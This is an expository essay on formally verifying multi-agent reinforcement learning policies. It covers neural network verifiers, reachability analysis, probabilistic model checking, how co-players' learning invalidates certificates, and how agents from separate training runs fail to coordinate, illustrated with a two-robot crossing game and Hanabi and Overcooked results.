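# Verifying multi-agent reinforcement learning: emergent behaviour, uncertainty from interaction, and the limits of classical tools

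## Learning agents, verifiers and the gap between them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have applied it to self-driving cars, traffic control and network routing. In formal verification, an older branch of computer science, researchers prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Such proofs would be useful where learned behaviour controls something dangerous. Researchers can now often produce them for a single learning program in a well-described environment, at least for modest requirements. Programs that learn alongside one another are harder to verify because the result of each program's action depends on what the others do, which nobody specified in advance.

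### Agents, policies and games

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic setting as a loop in which an agent picks an action, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before picking again. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the aim of learning is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of those numbers. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers that are set during training.

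The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Most versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that P does not change over time.

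In this model the agent sees the full state, but a robot with one forward camera sees only part of it. A partially observable model describes the robot's situation, because the agent receives only an observation with some information about the state. Memory then becomes useful, so a policy maps the whole history of observations and actions to the next action. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

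With several agents the model becomes a Markov game, which *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) credits to work by Shapley in 1953 and Littman in 1994. Each agent i has its own set of actions and its own policy, and the transition function becomes P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), so the next state depends on every agent's action. The agents may have separate rewards or share a single one, in which case the game is cooperative. Together, the agents' policies form the joint policy. An agent's co-players are all the other agents, whether they help it or compete with it. The most important consequence for verification is that the best an agent can achieve depends on the choices of all its co-players as well as its own policy, as Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

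In decentralised learning, each agent updates its policy from its own experience. This is the only option when agents must learn while operating, without a shared training phase. In centralised training with decentralised execution, which Amato calls the most common arrangement, the training procedure may use any available information, including the other agents' policies, but each agent then acts only on its own observations. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

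### What a verifier takes in and returns

Developers of neural network verification tools hold a yearly competition whose rules are a good guide to what such a tool does. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines one problem as a network, a property and a time limit. The property consists of a precondition, which defines a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which the network's output must satisfy for every input in that set. The tool returns a proof that the property holds, a counterexample (a concrete input that violates it), or no verdict. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, and a missing one earns nothing. A wrong verdict loses 150 points, which seems about right because such a tool is useful only if people can rely on it.

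A simple example shows how a proof differs from a test. Suppose a robot reads the distance x to the nearest obstacle, in metres, computes the score 0.5x − 1, and drives forward if the score is positive. The property to check is that the robot stays where it is for every reading from 0 to 1.5 metres. A tester tries readings of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4 and gets −0.9, −0.65 and −0.3, which shows that the property holds for those three readings. A verifier uses the fact that the score always rises with x, so its largest value in the range is −0.25, at x = 1.5. This proves that the score is negative, and the robot stays still, for every reading in the range. A real network's score does not rise so steadily, so many verifiers instead compute upper and lower bounds on it, and split the range into smaller pieces wherever the bounds are too loose to decide.

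The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a program has only finitely many possible inputs, trying them all is a proof. Dijkstra's claim in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence" is therefore slightly too strong. But exhaustive testing is rarely practical for agents that have memory. An agent that can receive any of 10 observations at each step has 10²⁰ possible observation histories after 20 steps, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 3,000 years.

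Proofs also have limits, because they apply to a mathematical model of the machine rather than to the machine itself. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round. The competition's organisers previously allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin. As Ladner and colleagues explain, two tools could then contradict each other and both count as correct, because one had proved the original property and the other had broken the loosened version. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly and allow only a tiny discrepancy in its output. A counterexample that relies on this allowance no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

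Rounding is a small example of how a proof depends on its assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, defines such a guarantee relative to a specification of what counts as safe and a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave. People have to supply both. Without a world model, a verifier can establish facts only about inputs and outputs, not about the outcomes most people care about. The toy robot's proof, for example, covers what the robot chooses to do but not whether a trolley rolls into it. A certificate, the result of a successful verification, therefore consists of a property, the system it was proved for, and the assumptions used in the proof.

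### Two robots at a crossing

Two robots, A and B, arrive at a one-cell-wide crossing at the same moment. Each chooses Go or Wait without seeing the other's choice. They share a reward of 1 if exactly one goes, 0 if both wait, and −10 if both go and collide.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10 | 1 |
| **A waits** | 1 | 0 |

The game has only four joint actions, and the requirement "no collision" rules out exactly one of them, so safety is easy to check by hand for the pair of robots. It is harder to express safety as a requirement on one robot.

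Whether A's Go is safe depends on what B does. Go appears in the worst cell of the table and in one of the two best, and only B's action differs between them. Suppose B goes with probability q. If A goes, the probability of a collision is q and the expected reward is (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q. If A waits, the expected reward is q. Going is therefore the better choice as long as q is below 1/12. The danger of A's Go cannot be calculated without q, and since the game is symmetric, the danger of B's Go likewise depends on how likely A is to go.

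An engineer might try to get round this by writing a separate rule for each robot. Forbidding each robot to go prevents collisions, but then neither crosses and the reward is 0. Permitting each to go leaves a collision possible. Letting A go and making B wait earns the full reward of 1, but this is a rule about the pair, because A can go safely only while B waits. Another engineer may have built an equally good team in which A waits and B goes. If A from the first team is paired with B from the second, both robots follow their rules and collide.

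Both of these arrangements are Nash equilibria. Zhang, Yang and Başar note that a Markov game can have more than one. The crossing is about the smallest game in which having several equilibria can lead to someone being hurt.

### The gap between verification and decentralised learning

In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (July 2026), Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini reviewed methods for checking policies after training. The most mature tools they found examine one decision at a time, much as in the toy example above; methods that follow an agent over many steps exist but scale badly. They list systems with several agents among the open challenges, writing that these expose "a gap between classical verification and decentralized learning". They argue that the field needs frameworks that can reason about emergent behaviour, uncertainty caused by interaction,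 and coordination that depends on history. Such frameworks would have to balance scalability against soundness, the guarantee that a tool never certifies a false property.

Marzari and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to scale. The number of joint actions multiplies with every agent, so two robots with two actions each have 4 joint actions, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. Agents that must coordinate on partial information also tend to need memory, which raises the problem of histories again. The paper argues that the problem is also conceptual, because correct behaviour has to be defined in terms of interactions and the decisions of separate agents. The crossing example supports this, since it has only four joint actions and a single time step, yet whether A's Go is safe still depends on B.

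Their formal problem is narrower than the gap they describe. It covers cooperative teams that have finished training, usually centralised training, and it defines a team as unsafe if at least one agent can violate the required behaviour. They leave open when such agent-by-agent checks are enough to ensure the team is safe. They add that opponents, or a mixture of cooperation and competition, would change both what the problem means and how hard it is. They include decentralised learning, in which agents update their policies separately, in their description of the gap but not in the formal problem.

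The survey also leaves "interaction-induced uncertainty" undefined, using the phrase only once, in the sentence about what new frameworks should handle. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026), which concerns systems built from large language models, defines a similar term, "interaction uncertainty", as what arises when a system deals with people, organisations or other AI agents whose behaviour is strategic and beyond its control. That is close, but too narrow for the crossing, where A can be uncertain about B even if B is not strategic and only has a fixed habit that A has never had the chance to observe. A better working definition of interaction-induced uncertainty is uncertainty about outcomes that exists because the co-players' behaviour is unknown, changes, or responds to the agent's own policy.

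The last of these possibilities, a response to the agent itself, is easy to overlook. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a good example. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its makers can conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But if human drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold, even though the car hasn't changed. A proof would have the same weakness as this test-based estimate if its world model described only how people drove before they adapted.

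At the crossing, the only unknown about B is how often it goes, and even an upper limit on that number is useful. If B goes at most one time in a hundred, A can go with at most a 1% chance of a collision. There is no such obvious number for agents that have memory, act over hundreds of steps and meet co-players that may still be learning. What must an engineer know about these co-players before a guarantee means anything?

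## Where classical verification assumes a fixed environment

To get a guarantee about one agent, an engineer has to describe the agent's surroundings, including its co-players, in as much detail as the verification tool requires. Researchers use three main families of tools on learned policies: some check a network's output over a set of inputs, some follow a controller and its surroundings through time, and some compute the probability of an outcome. Each family has one specific place where the co-players' behaviour would have to be described, and that description stays fixed for as long as the proof is in use.

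### Checking one decision

For a single decision, Marzari and colleagues write the policy network, the allowed inputs and the unsafe outputs as a triple ⟨f, X, Y⟩, and ask whether at least one x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. In their example, X contains every sensor reading within a small error of the reading for an obstacle directly ahead, and Y contains every output that would send the robot forward.

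Constraint solving is one way to decide the question. The tool writes the network and the unsafe condition as a system of equations and inequalities and searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and a search that finishes without finding one proves that the unsafe condition cannot occur. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged (on) and turn negative ones into zero (off). Once the solver has fixed which units are on, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

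The alternative is bound propagation. For example, a robot might measure the distance x to an obstacle in metres and set its speed to u = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), so that it drives at 1 metre per second when the obstacle is more than a metre away and slows steadily as it gets closer. The property to prove is that u stays below 1.6 for every x from 0 to 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the tool bounds their difference between −1 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. It then splits the range at x = 1. The lower half gives speeds from 0 to 1, but the upper half still gives 0 to 2. Splitting the upper half at 1.5 gives speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 in both pieces, which completes the proof.

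Simple intervals give loose bounds here because they ignore that both terms depend on the same x. Linear bound propagation keeps each term as a formula in x. Above x = 1 both units are on, so u = x − (x − 1) = 1 exactly, and a single split is enough. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues, combines linear bounds with repeated splitting and runs on graphics processors.

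Verification time varies enormously. A standard test is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 45 networks that each have 300 units and five inputs. When researchers first posed these problems, solvers took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues now allow 116 seconds for each problem. On a harder benchmark, a set of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 queries within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. Finding all the unsafe inputs takes even longer than finding one. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method needed 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region of a small aircraft policy, while a sampling method covered about 90% of it in 0.3 seconds, with a small error that an exact method would not allow.

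None of these calculations includes the environment. Marzari and colleagues note that the tool evaluates such a property "independently of the environment". A person considers the environment earlier, when deciding that going forward is unsafe in the situations in X, based on what they believe the obstacle will do.

One of the competition's benchmarks, cersyve, is an exception. It covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and its designers built the system's dynamics into the network that the tool examines. The tool must then show that the system, once inside a region that a network has marked as safe, never leaves it. Such a proof covers future behaviour, but only for the environment fixed in the weights of the network under test.

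### Following the loop through time

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) defines a control system as a pair (P, N), where N is the network and P is the plant, meaning whatever the network controls. At step k, the network computes a control input uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁) from the previous state, and the plant produces the next state xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ). A verification tool receives P, N, a set of starting states and a set of bad states, and must determine whether any run reaches a bad state.

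Suppose the robot above updates its speed every half second and the obstacle is a parked trolley. The plant is then x − 0.5u. Starting 2 metres away, the robot is at 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 metres after successive steps, and it never reaches 0. To prove this for every start and for all time, a tool can look for an inductive invariant. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a set that includes every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and has no step leading out of it. The set of all positive distances is one such set here, because the distance halves from 1 metre or less, and from further away it falls by half a metre and stays above 0.5.

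If the trolley rolls towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the gap closes by another 0.25 metres per step, and the distances are 2, 1.25, 0.5 and 0. The robot hits the trolley after a second and a half. The robot's network and the certificate for its top speed are the same as before, but P has changed, and the proof used the same function P at every step.

Whether the loop ever reaches a bad state is undecidable in general, so no program can answer the question correctly in every case. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this even for a plant that returns the network's output as the next state. A network with three inputs and three outputs can carry out one step of a very simple computer, so the loop can run any program, and predicting whether it reaches a bad state is equivalent to predicting whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Practical tools such as *ReachNN* (2019) therefore compute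 sets that are certain to contain every reachable state but may contain others. Marzari and colleagues explain that this excess grows with the number of steps and can make a proof fail even when the real system is safe.

ACAS Xu shows how much the choice of plant matters. One of its best-known single-decision properties is that the system commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, pointed out that this does not prove the turn avoids the collision. They started from near-collisions, with the two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. If any path led back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the system was unsafe. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they only had to run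 the networks on a finite number of inputs. The collisions they found also occurred in the original system without rounding.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Such generous assumptions make a counterexample stronger, since a system that fails against a straight-flying intruder also fails against any wider class of intruders that includes it. A proof of safety against straight-flying intruders does not extend to that wider class. Bak and Tran could guarantee safety for the rounded system with tighter limits on the protected aircraft's speed, but only against intruders that never turn, which excludes intruders with their own avoidance systems.

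Engineers can loosen the assumption somewhat. Anderson and colleagues use a function that lists, for each state and action, every next state that could follow. If the list allows for a trolley moving at up to 0.5 metres per second, the attempted proof for the toy robot correctly fails. The list still has to be correct and stay correct, and their method assumes the learner has it as an explicit formula.

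### Computing the probability of an outcome

Probabilistic model checking takes as input a Markov decision process with labelled states and a property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must eventually deliver a package while always avoiding collisions.

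Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, explain the method on a children's board game. The players throw a die to gather fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. One face moves the raven, four pick a particular fruit, and one lets the players choose. The tool, called Storm, assigns each state s a value v(s), the highest probability of winning from there. A won game has value 1 and a lost one has value 0. For the rest,

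v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′),

so the value of a state is the average value of its successors, weighted by their probabilities, under the best available action. Solving these equations for all 22,469 states gives a winning probability of 0.63 at the start, along with a policy that achieves it. The tool can also compare the number with a threshold and return yes or no. If the policy is already given, each state has only one action, the maximum disappears from the equation, and the model becomes a Markov chain, a process that runs by chance alone.

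The main difficulty is the size of the model, because each new variable multiplies the number of states. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) report in *Probabilistic Model Checking* that researchers have analysed models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states, using compact representations that exploit regular structure. Complicated properties also make verification harder. Marzari and colleagues define a violation as any run of the policy, from an allowed starting state, that breaks the temporal-logic formula. To find one, the tool turns the formula into a state machine that tracks progress towards satisfying it, then explores all combinations of that machine's states with the model's. The combined model can be exponentially larger than the original. Volk and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable if the agent sees only part of the state.

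The transition probabilities P describe the environment. Volk and colleagues tested how much the winning probability depends on them by letting the probability of each face of the die vary by up to 1/36 from its usual 1/6. The best achievable winning probability could then range from 0.43 to 0.80. They found that this small change to the die mattered far more than the players' strategy.

### The environment that one agent faces

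In a Markov game the transition function P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) needs every agent's action, but a single-agent tool has room for only one. To use such a tool on agent i, an engineer has to average over what the others do. Write a₋ᵢ for a combination of actions by all co-players and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that they choose it in state s. Then agent i faces the transition probabilities

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

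where the sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ. This is the agent's induced environment. If the co-players have memory, s must include its contents, since otherwise their behaviour would not depend on s alone.

This works as long as π₋ᵢ stays fixed. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the result as an ordinary stationary decision process for a single agent, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) adds that single-agent learning methods are then sufficient. But Pᵢ depends on the co-players' policies, so it generally changes when those policies change, even though the game's own P does not.

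At the crossing from the previous section, suppose robot A goes half the time and robot B goes with probability 0.01. The collision risk is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, per encounter. Over ten independent encounters, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, so an engineer could certify A for a risk below 5%. B then retrains and now goes with probability 0.3. Although A's policy and the layout of the crossing haven't changed, the risk rises to 15% per encounter and 80% over ten.

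A's expected reward also changes, from 0.45 per encounter to −1. More generally, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change while the game and its own policy stay fixed. Learning algorithms have the same weakness as verifiers. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) explains that most of them assume transitions and rewards always follow the same rules. A learning agent keeps receiving rewards, so repeated collisions will eventually push A towards waiting, but a certificate has no such feedback and still shows the old value.

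The engineer also cannot treat the co-players' changes as random noise and add a margin for it. A 2023 survey, also titled *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attributes these changes to a structured learning process. B's jump from 0.01 to 0.3 will not average out over the next hundred encounters.

### How fast a certificate goes out of date

Small updates to the co-players' policies should change verified probabilities only slightly, and the change can be bounded. The total variation between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. For a robot that either goes or waits, it is the size of the change in the probability of going. Let ε be the largest total variation, over all states, between the co-players' old and new distributions over actions. If the agent's own policy and the game stay the same, the probability of any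 event over H steps changes by at most Hε.

We can run the old and new systems side by side and match their random choices so that, at each step, the old and new co-players pick different actions with probability at most ε. The two runs are identical until those actions first differ, so the chance of any difference within H steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which is never more than Hε. The probability of any event within those H steps therefore changes by at most the same amount. If several co-players choose independently, ε is at most the sum of their individual changes.

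The table applies this to ten encounters at the crossing.

| B's probability of going | Risk per encounter | Risk over ten | True change | Bound on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (certified) | 0.5% | 4.9% | | |
| 0.012 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 0.95 points | 2 points |
| 0.3 | 15% | 80% | 75 points | 290 points |

The bound is useful for the small update, although it is about twice the true change because it must hold for every possible policy of A, including one that always goes. It is vacuous for the large update, since no probability can change by more than 100 points.

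The bound is much harder to meet for long tasks. To keep a 200-step certificate within 10 percentage points of its stated probability, ε must be no more than 0.0005. The bound is especially hard to meet for deterministic policies, because changing the action in even one state makes ε equal to 1. The engineer can get a tighter bound by adding up the expected change over the states the certified system visits, instead of multiplying the worst change by H. If B's new policy differs in only one state, and the certified system enters that state at most once per run and in one run out of a thousand, the probability of any event changes by at most 0.1 percentage points.

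Even so, a fresh calculation usually gives a tighter estimate than the bound. In the orchard game, shifting the probability of each face of the die by 1/36 gives a total variation distance of at most 1/12 per throw. Games last about 21 rounds, so the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, while the exact analysis by Volk and colleagues found a change of no more than 20. The exact analysis requires a complete model and correct limits on the new probabilities, whereas the bound requires only ε.

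### Frozen teams, unfamiliar partners and continuing learners

How serious this is depends on what happens after training. In a frozen team, the agents trained together and none of them changes afterwards, so each agent's induced environment is fixed. If the policies and the game are known, the whole system is a Markov chain and the assumptions of the classical tools hold. The obstacle is the number of states. Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells have up to 10²⁰ joint positions, not counting the contents of their memories, compared with a little over 10¹⁰ states in the Bluetooth models. This is a severe practical problem, but verification researchers have worked on problems of this kind for decades.

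Unfamiliar partners are also fixed, but they did not train with the agent. Each team's certificate may be correct for that team, as with the two crossing teams, where A learned to go first in one and B in the other. But the certificate assumes that the agent will meet the co-players in the model, which is false when its partners are unfamiliar. An engineer who has all the candidates can in principle check every mixture, though 20 separately trained teams with five roles each give 3.2 million line-ups. Partners from another manufacturer may not be available to check.

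Averaging over the possible partners does not fully solve this either. If 1% of the robots A might meet always go and the other 99% never do, the average probability of going is 0.01, the same as for the original B. But if A has all ten encounters with the same robot, the chance of at least one collision is about 1%, not 4.9%, because only a few partners pose any danger. After one collision, another is much more likely than the average would suggest. The partner's identity is a hidden part of the state, and a model that omits it gives the wrong probabilities for repeated encounters.

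Continuing learners keep updating after deployment, which violates the assumption that transition probabilities stay the same over time. An update can even arrive during the period a certificate covers. If B's probability of going has risen by 0.002 at the first encounter, by 0.004 at the second and so on up to the tenth, the changes add up to a bound of 11 points, compared with 2 for a single update of 0.002. The true risk roughly doubles, from 4.9% to 10%. For a steady drift like this, the bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

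The obvious remedy, verifying again after every update, currently takes a lot of computation. Delgrange calls training first and verifying afterwards brittle where agents must keep adapting, and argues for making verification part of learning. A complete run of the 186 ACAS Xu problems can take six hours at the competition's time limits, during which co-players that update once a minute would change 360 times. Anderson and colleagues considered repeated verification of neural networks inside a learning loop computationally infeasible, so they verified only a simpler backup policy that takes over when the network's proposed action is risky. Their environments, though, stayed within known limits. Repeated verification also requires access to the co-players' current policies, which a competitor is unlikely to provide.

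### Leaving the co-players' choices open

Classical verification can address much of this by leaving participants' choices open in the model, which researchers call nondeterminism, and proving that the property holds whatever they choose. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe this as the natural approach in computer security, where the open choices represent an attacker's possible actions. An engineer could represent the co-players in the same way.

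The reply also covers learning. In the models that Volk and colleagues describe, the rule that settles the open choices may depend on the entire history of the run, so it can represent a co-player that adjusts its behaviour after each encounter. A classical tool can therefore produce a guarantee that holds however the co-players learn, as long as the model includes every action open to them.

A guarantee that holds whatever B does is of little use here, because it must cover the case where B always goes. If A goes half the time, its worst-case risk is 50% per encounter and 99.9% over ten encounters. A can keep that risk at zero only by never going, and if B's engineer is equally cautious, the robots are back to the safe but useless rule under which neither crosses.

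A more useful guarantee needs some restriction on B. Storm accepts ranges of probabilities, as in the die experiment, so an engineer could specify that B goes with a probability of at most 0.02. A's risk is then at most 1% per encounter and 9.6% over ten, even if B varies its behaviour within that range. Other restrictions treat co-players as opponents or as rational players with their own goals. Each guarantee holds only while the co-players satisfy the restriction, so this one would no longer apply if B retrained and went with a probability of 0.3. To justify the 0.02 limit, the engineer would have to know what behaviour B's training can produce, which depends on A's behaviour during that training if the two robots learn together.

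## How decentralised learning settles on joint behaviour nobody specified

When robots A and B learn together, each trains on data that includes the other's behaviour, which changes as training goes on. Even with a very simple learning algorithm, the robots can adapt to each other until they settle on stable joint behaviour that no engineer chose.

### Two learners in each other's data

In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward the agent will get if it takes a in s and then makes the best choices it knows. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, describe the simplest way to use the method in a game, which is called independent learning. Every agent runs its own copy and handles the others' actions like any other feature of its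 surroundings. With two agents, each step produces two updates:

Q₁(s, a₁) ← (1 − α) · Q₁(s, a₁) + α · [r₁ + γ · maxₐ Q₁(s′, a)]

Q₂(s, a₂) ← (1 − α) · Q₂(s, a₂) + α · [r₂ + γ · maxₐ Q₂(s′, a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new experience moves an entry. The discount factor is γ. Each agent usually takes the action with the highest entry for the current state, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking an action at random.

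Agent 1's formula does not include agent 2's action, although that action helps determine both the reward r₁ and the next state s′. Agent 1 is in effect estimating the value of its actions in its induced environment. When agent 2 updates its table, it may start to act differently, which changes that environment and the data for agent 1's next updates. Agent 1's new behaviour then changes agent 2's data. Q-learning converges to the best policy for a single agent in a fixed environment under certain conditions. Calvano and colleagues point out that there is no such general guarantee for several learners, so researchers have to check after a run whether the agents have settled.

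Each encounter at the crossing stands alone, so the term for future reward drops out and each update moves an entry towards the latest reward. Suppose α is 0.5, every entry starts at zero, and both robots go in the first encounter and crash. A then happens to explore by going in each of the next three.

| Encounter | A | B | Reward | A's entry for Go | A's entry for Wait | B's entry for Go | B's entry for Wait |
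|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goes | goes | −10 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | goes | waits | 1 | −2 | 0 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | goes | waits | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | goes | waits | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −5 | 0.88 |

After the fourth encounter, A's highest entry is for Go and B's is for Wait, so both robots now repeat these actions without exploring. Neither program contains a rule about priority. If B had explored in those three encounters instead, B would now go and A would wait.

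The correct value of A's Go also changed during training. While B chose at random, its expected reward was 1 − 11 × 0.5 = −4.5. Once B always waited, it was 1. B had stopped going because of a crash that A had helped cause, so A's early behaviour shaped the data from which A later learned that going was safe.

### Why separate runs disagree

"A goes first" is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all the agents follow it. Both robots use the same algorithm and the same starting entries, so chance alone decides which convention a run reaches. If exploration stops too early, a crash can leave both robots waiting permanently. If exploration fades slowly enough for every run to reach one of the two conventions, each robot goes first in half the runs.

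When A from one run meets B from another, each goes with probability ½, independently of the other. They collide a quarter of the time, both wait a quarter of the time, and cross properly in the remaining half, so the average reward is ¼ × (−10) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × 1 = −2. This is their cross-play score, the average reward with partners from a separate training run. Their self-play score, with the partners they trained with, is 1. Robots that tossed a coin at every encounter would also average −2, and robots that always waited would do better, averaging 0.

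*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) gives an even smaller example. Two agents each choose left or right, and receive 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Teams that have settled on different sides score 1 in self-play, but agents paired across those teams score −1. The paper calls this "mutually incompatible symmetry breaking". A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping left and right or, at the crossing, swapping the two robots. A team has to break the symmetry to earn the full reward, but nothing ensures that separate runs break it the same way.

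Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced a training method called other-play to address this problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Each agent trains under its own random relabelling of the game, so arbitrary conventions no longer help. In their example, two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so players from separate runs match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-play settles on the 0.9 lever and gets 0.9 with any partner that reasons the same way.

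The crossing has no equivalent of the odd lever. If nothing distinguishes the robots, both must follow the same rule and go with some probability q. Their average reward is then 2q(1 − q) − 10q², which is highest at q = 1/12. At that value they average 1/12 and collide in one encounter out of 144. This is much better than −2, but it loses nearly all the benefit of a convention.

### How large the gap is in practice

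Hu and colleagues measured the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own and have a limited supply of hints. A perfect score is 25. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training), and played 10,000 games for every pairing. A leading self-play method scored 23.97 in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play, where agents from different training runs are paired. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and a partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card". Training with other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play.

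The collapse to 2.52 is an extreme case. Hu and colleagues also used a published self-play bot that scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 when paired with versions of itself that differed only in the seed. They had picked the bot for its high cross-play score, so this three-point drop probably understates the usual gap.

A low cross-play score may only mean that the agents face situations they never saw in training, so it does not prove that they have different conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) show this in *OvercookedV2* with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights an odd- or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal. Bob can always work out the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. The researchers trained ten pairs with independent Q-learning. Each Bob saw only the bulbs that his own Alice used, so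 he failed with the other Alices. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with all of them.

The next experiment tested for the same problem in Overcooked, a kitchen simulation in which two agents cook and deliver dishes. It used ten agents per method, trained with different seeds, and ran 500 episodes. In a second version, agents still trained only with their own partners but started episodes from situations that had come up when agents from different runs played together. This removed much of the gap in the original kitchens but helped much less in new kitchens where only one agent can see the recipe.

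| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Original, Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| New, Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| New, Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |

In the new kitchens, agents developed signals such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Partners from other runs could not interpret these signals, and either stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. An engineer can fix failures in unfamiliar situations by training agents on more of those situations, but fixing a clash of conventions requires some kind of agreement between the people who build the agents.

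### Whether a new seed is a new partner

Researchers usually run cross-play between copies of one program that differ only in their seed, but real partners would come from other teams that write their own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether cross-play between seeds is a fair substitute for cross-play between separate implementations. They built 22 implementations of other-play for the cooperative card game Yokai, varying details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. They discarded 11 implementations that did poorly even in self-play. Among the rest, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 across implementations, a difference well within the statistical error.

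This is reassuring only for teams that have all agreed to use other-play. Wolski and colleagues tested one learning rule in one game, and other-play is designed to suppress the arbitrary choices that might otherwise vary between implementations. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports Hanabi results that show how misleading agreement across seeds can be when the partner follows another method. Agents trained with a large bonus for varying their actions scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 when paired with agents from other seeds. The same agents scored only 4.41 with a bot that plays by conventions popular among human players. All the runs had settled on compatible conventions, so cross-play between them could not reveal that outsiders used different ones.

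### Where the gap nearly disappears

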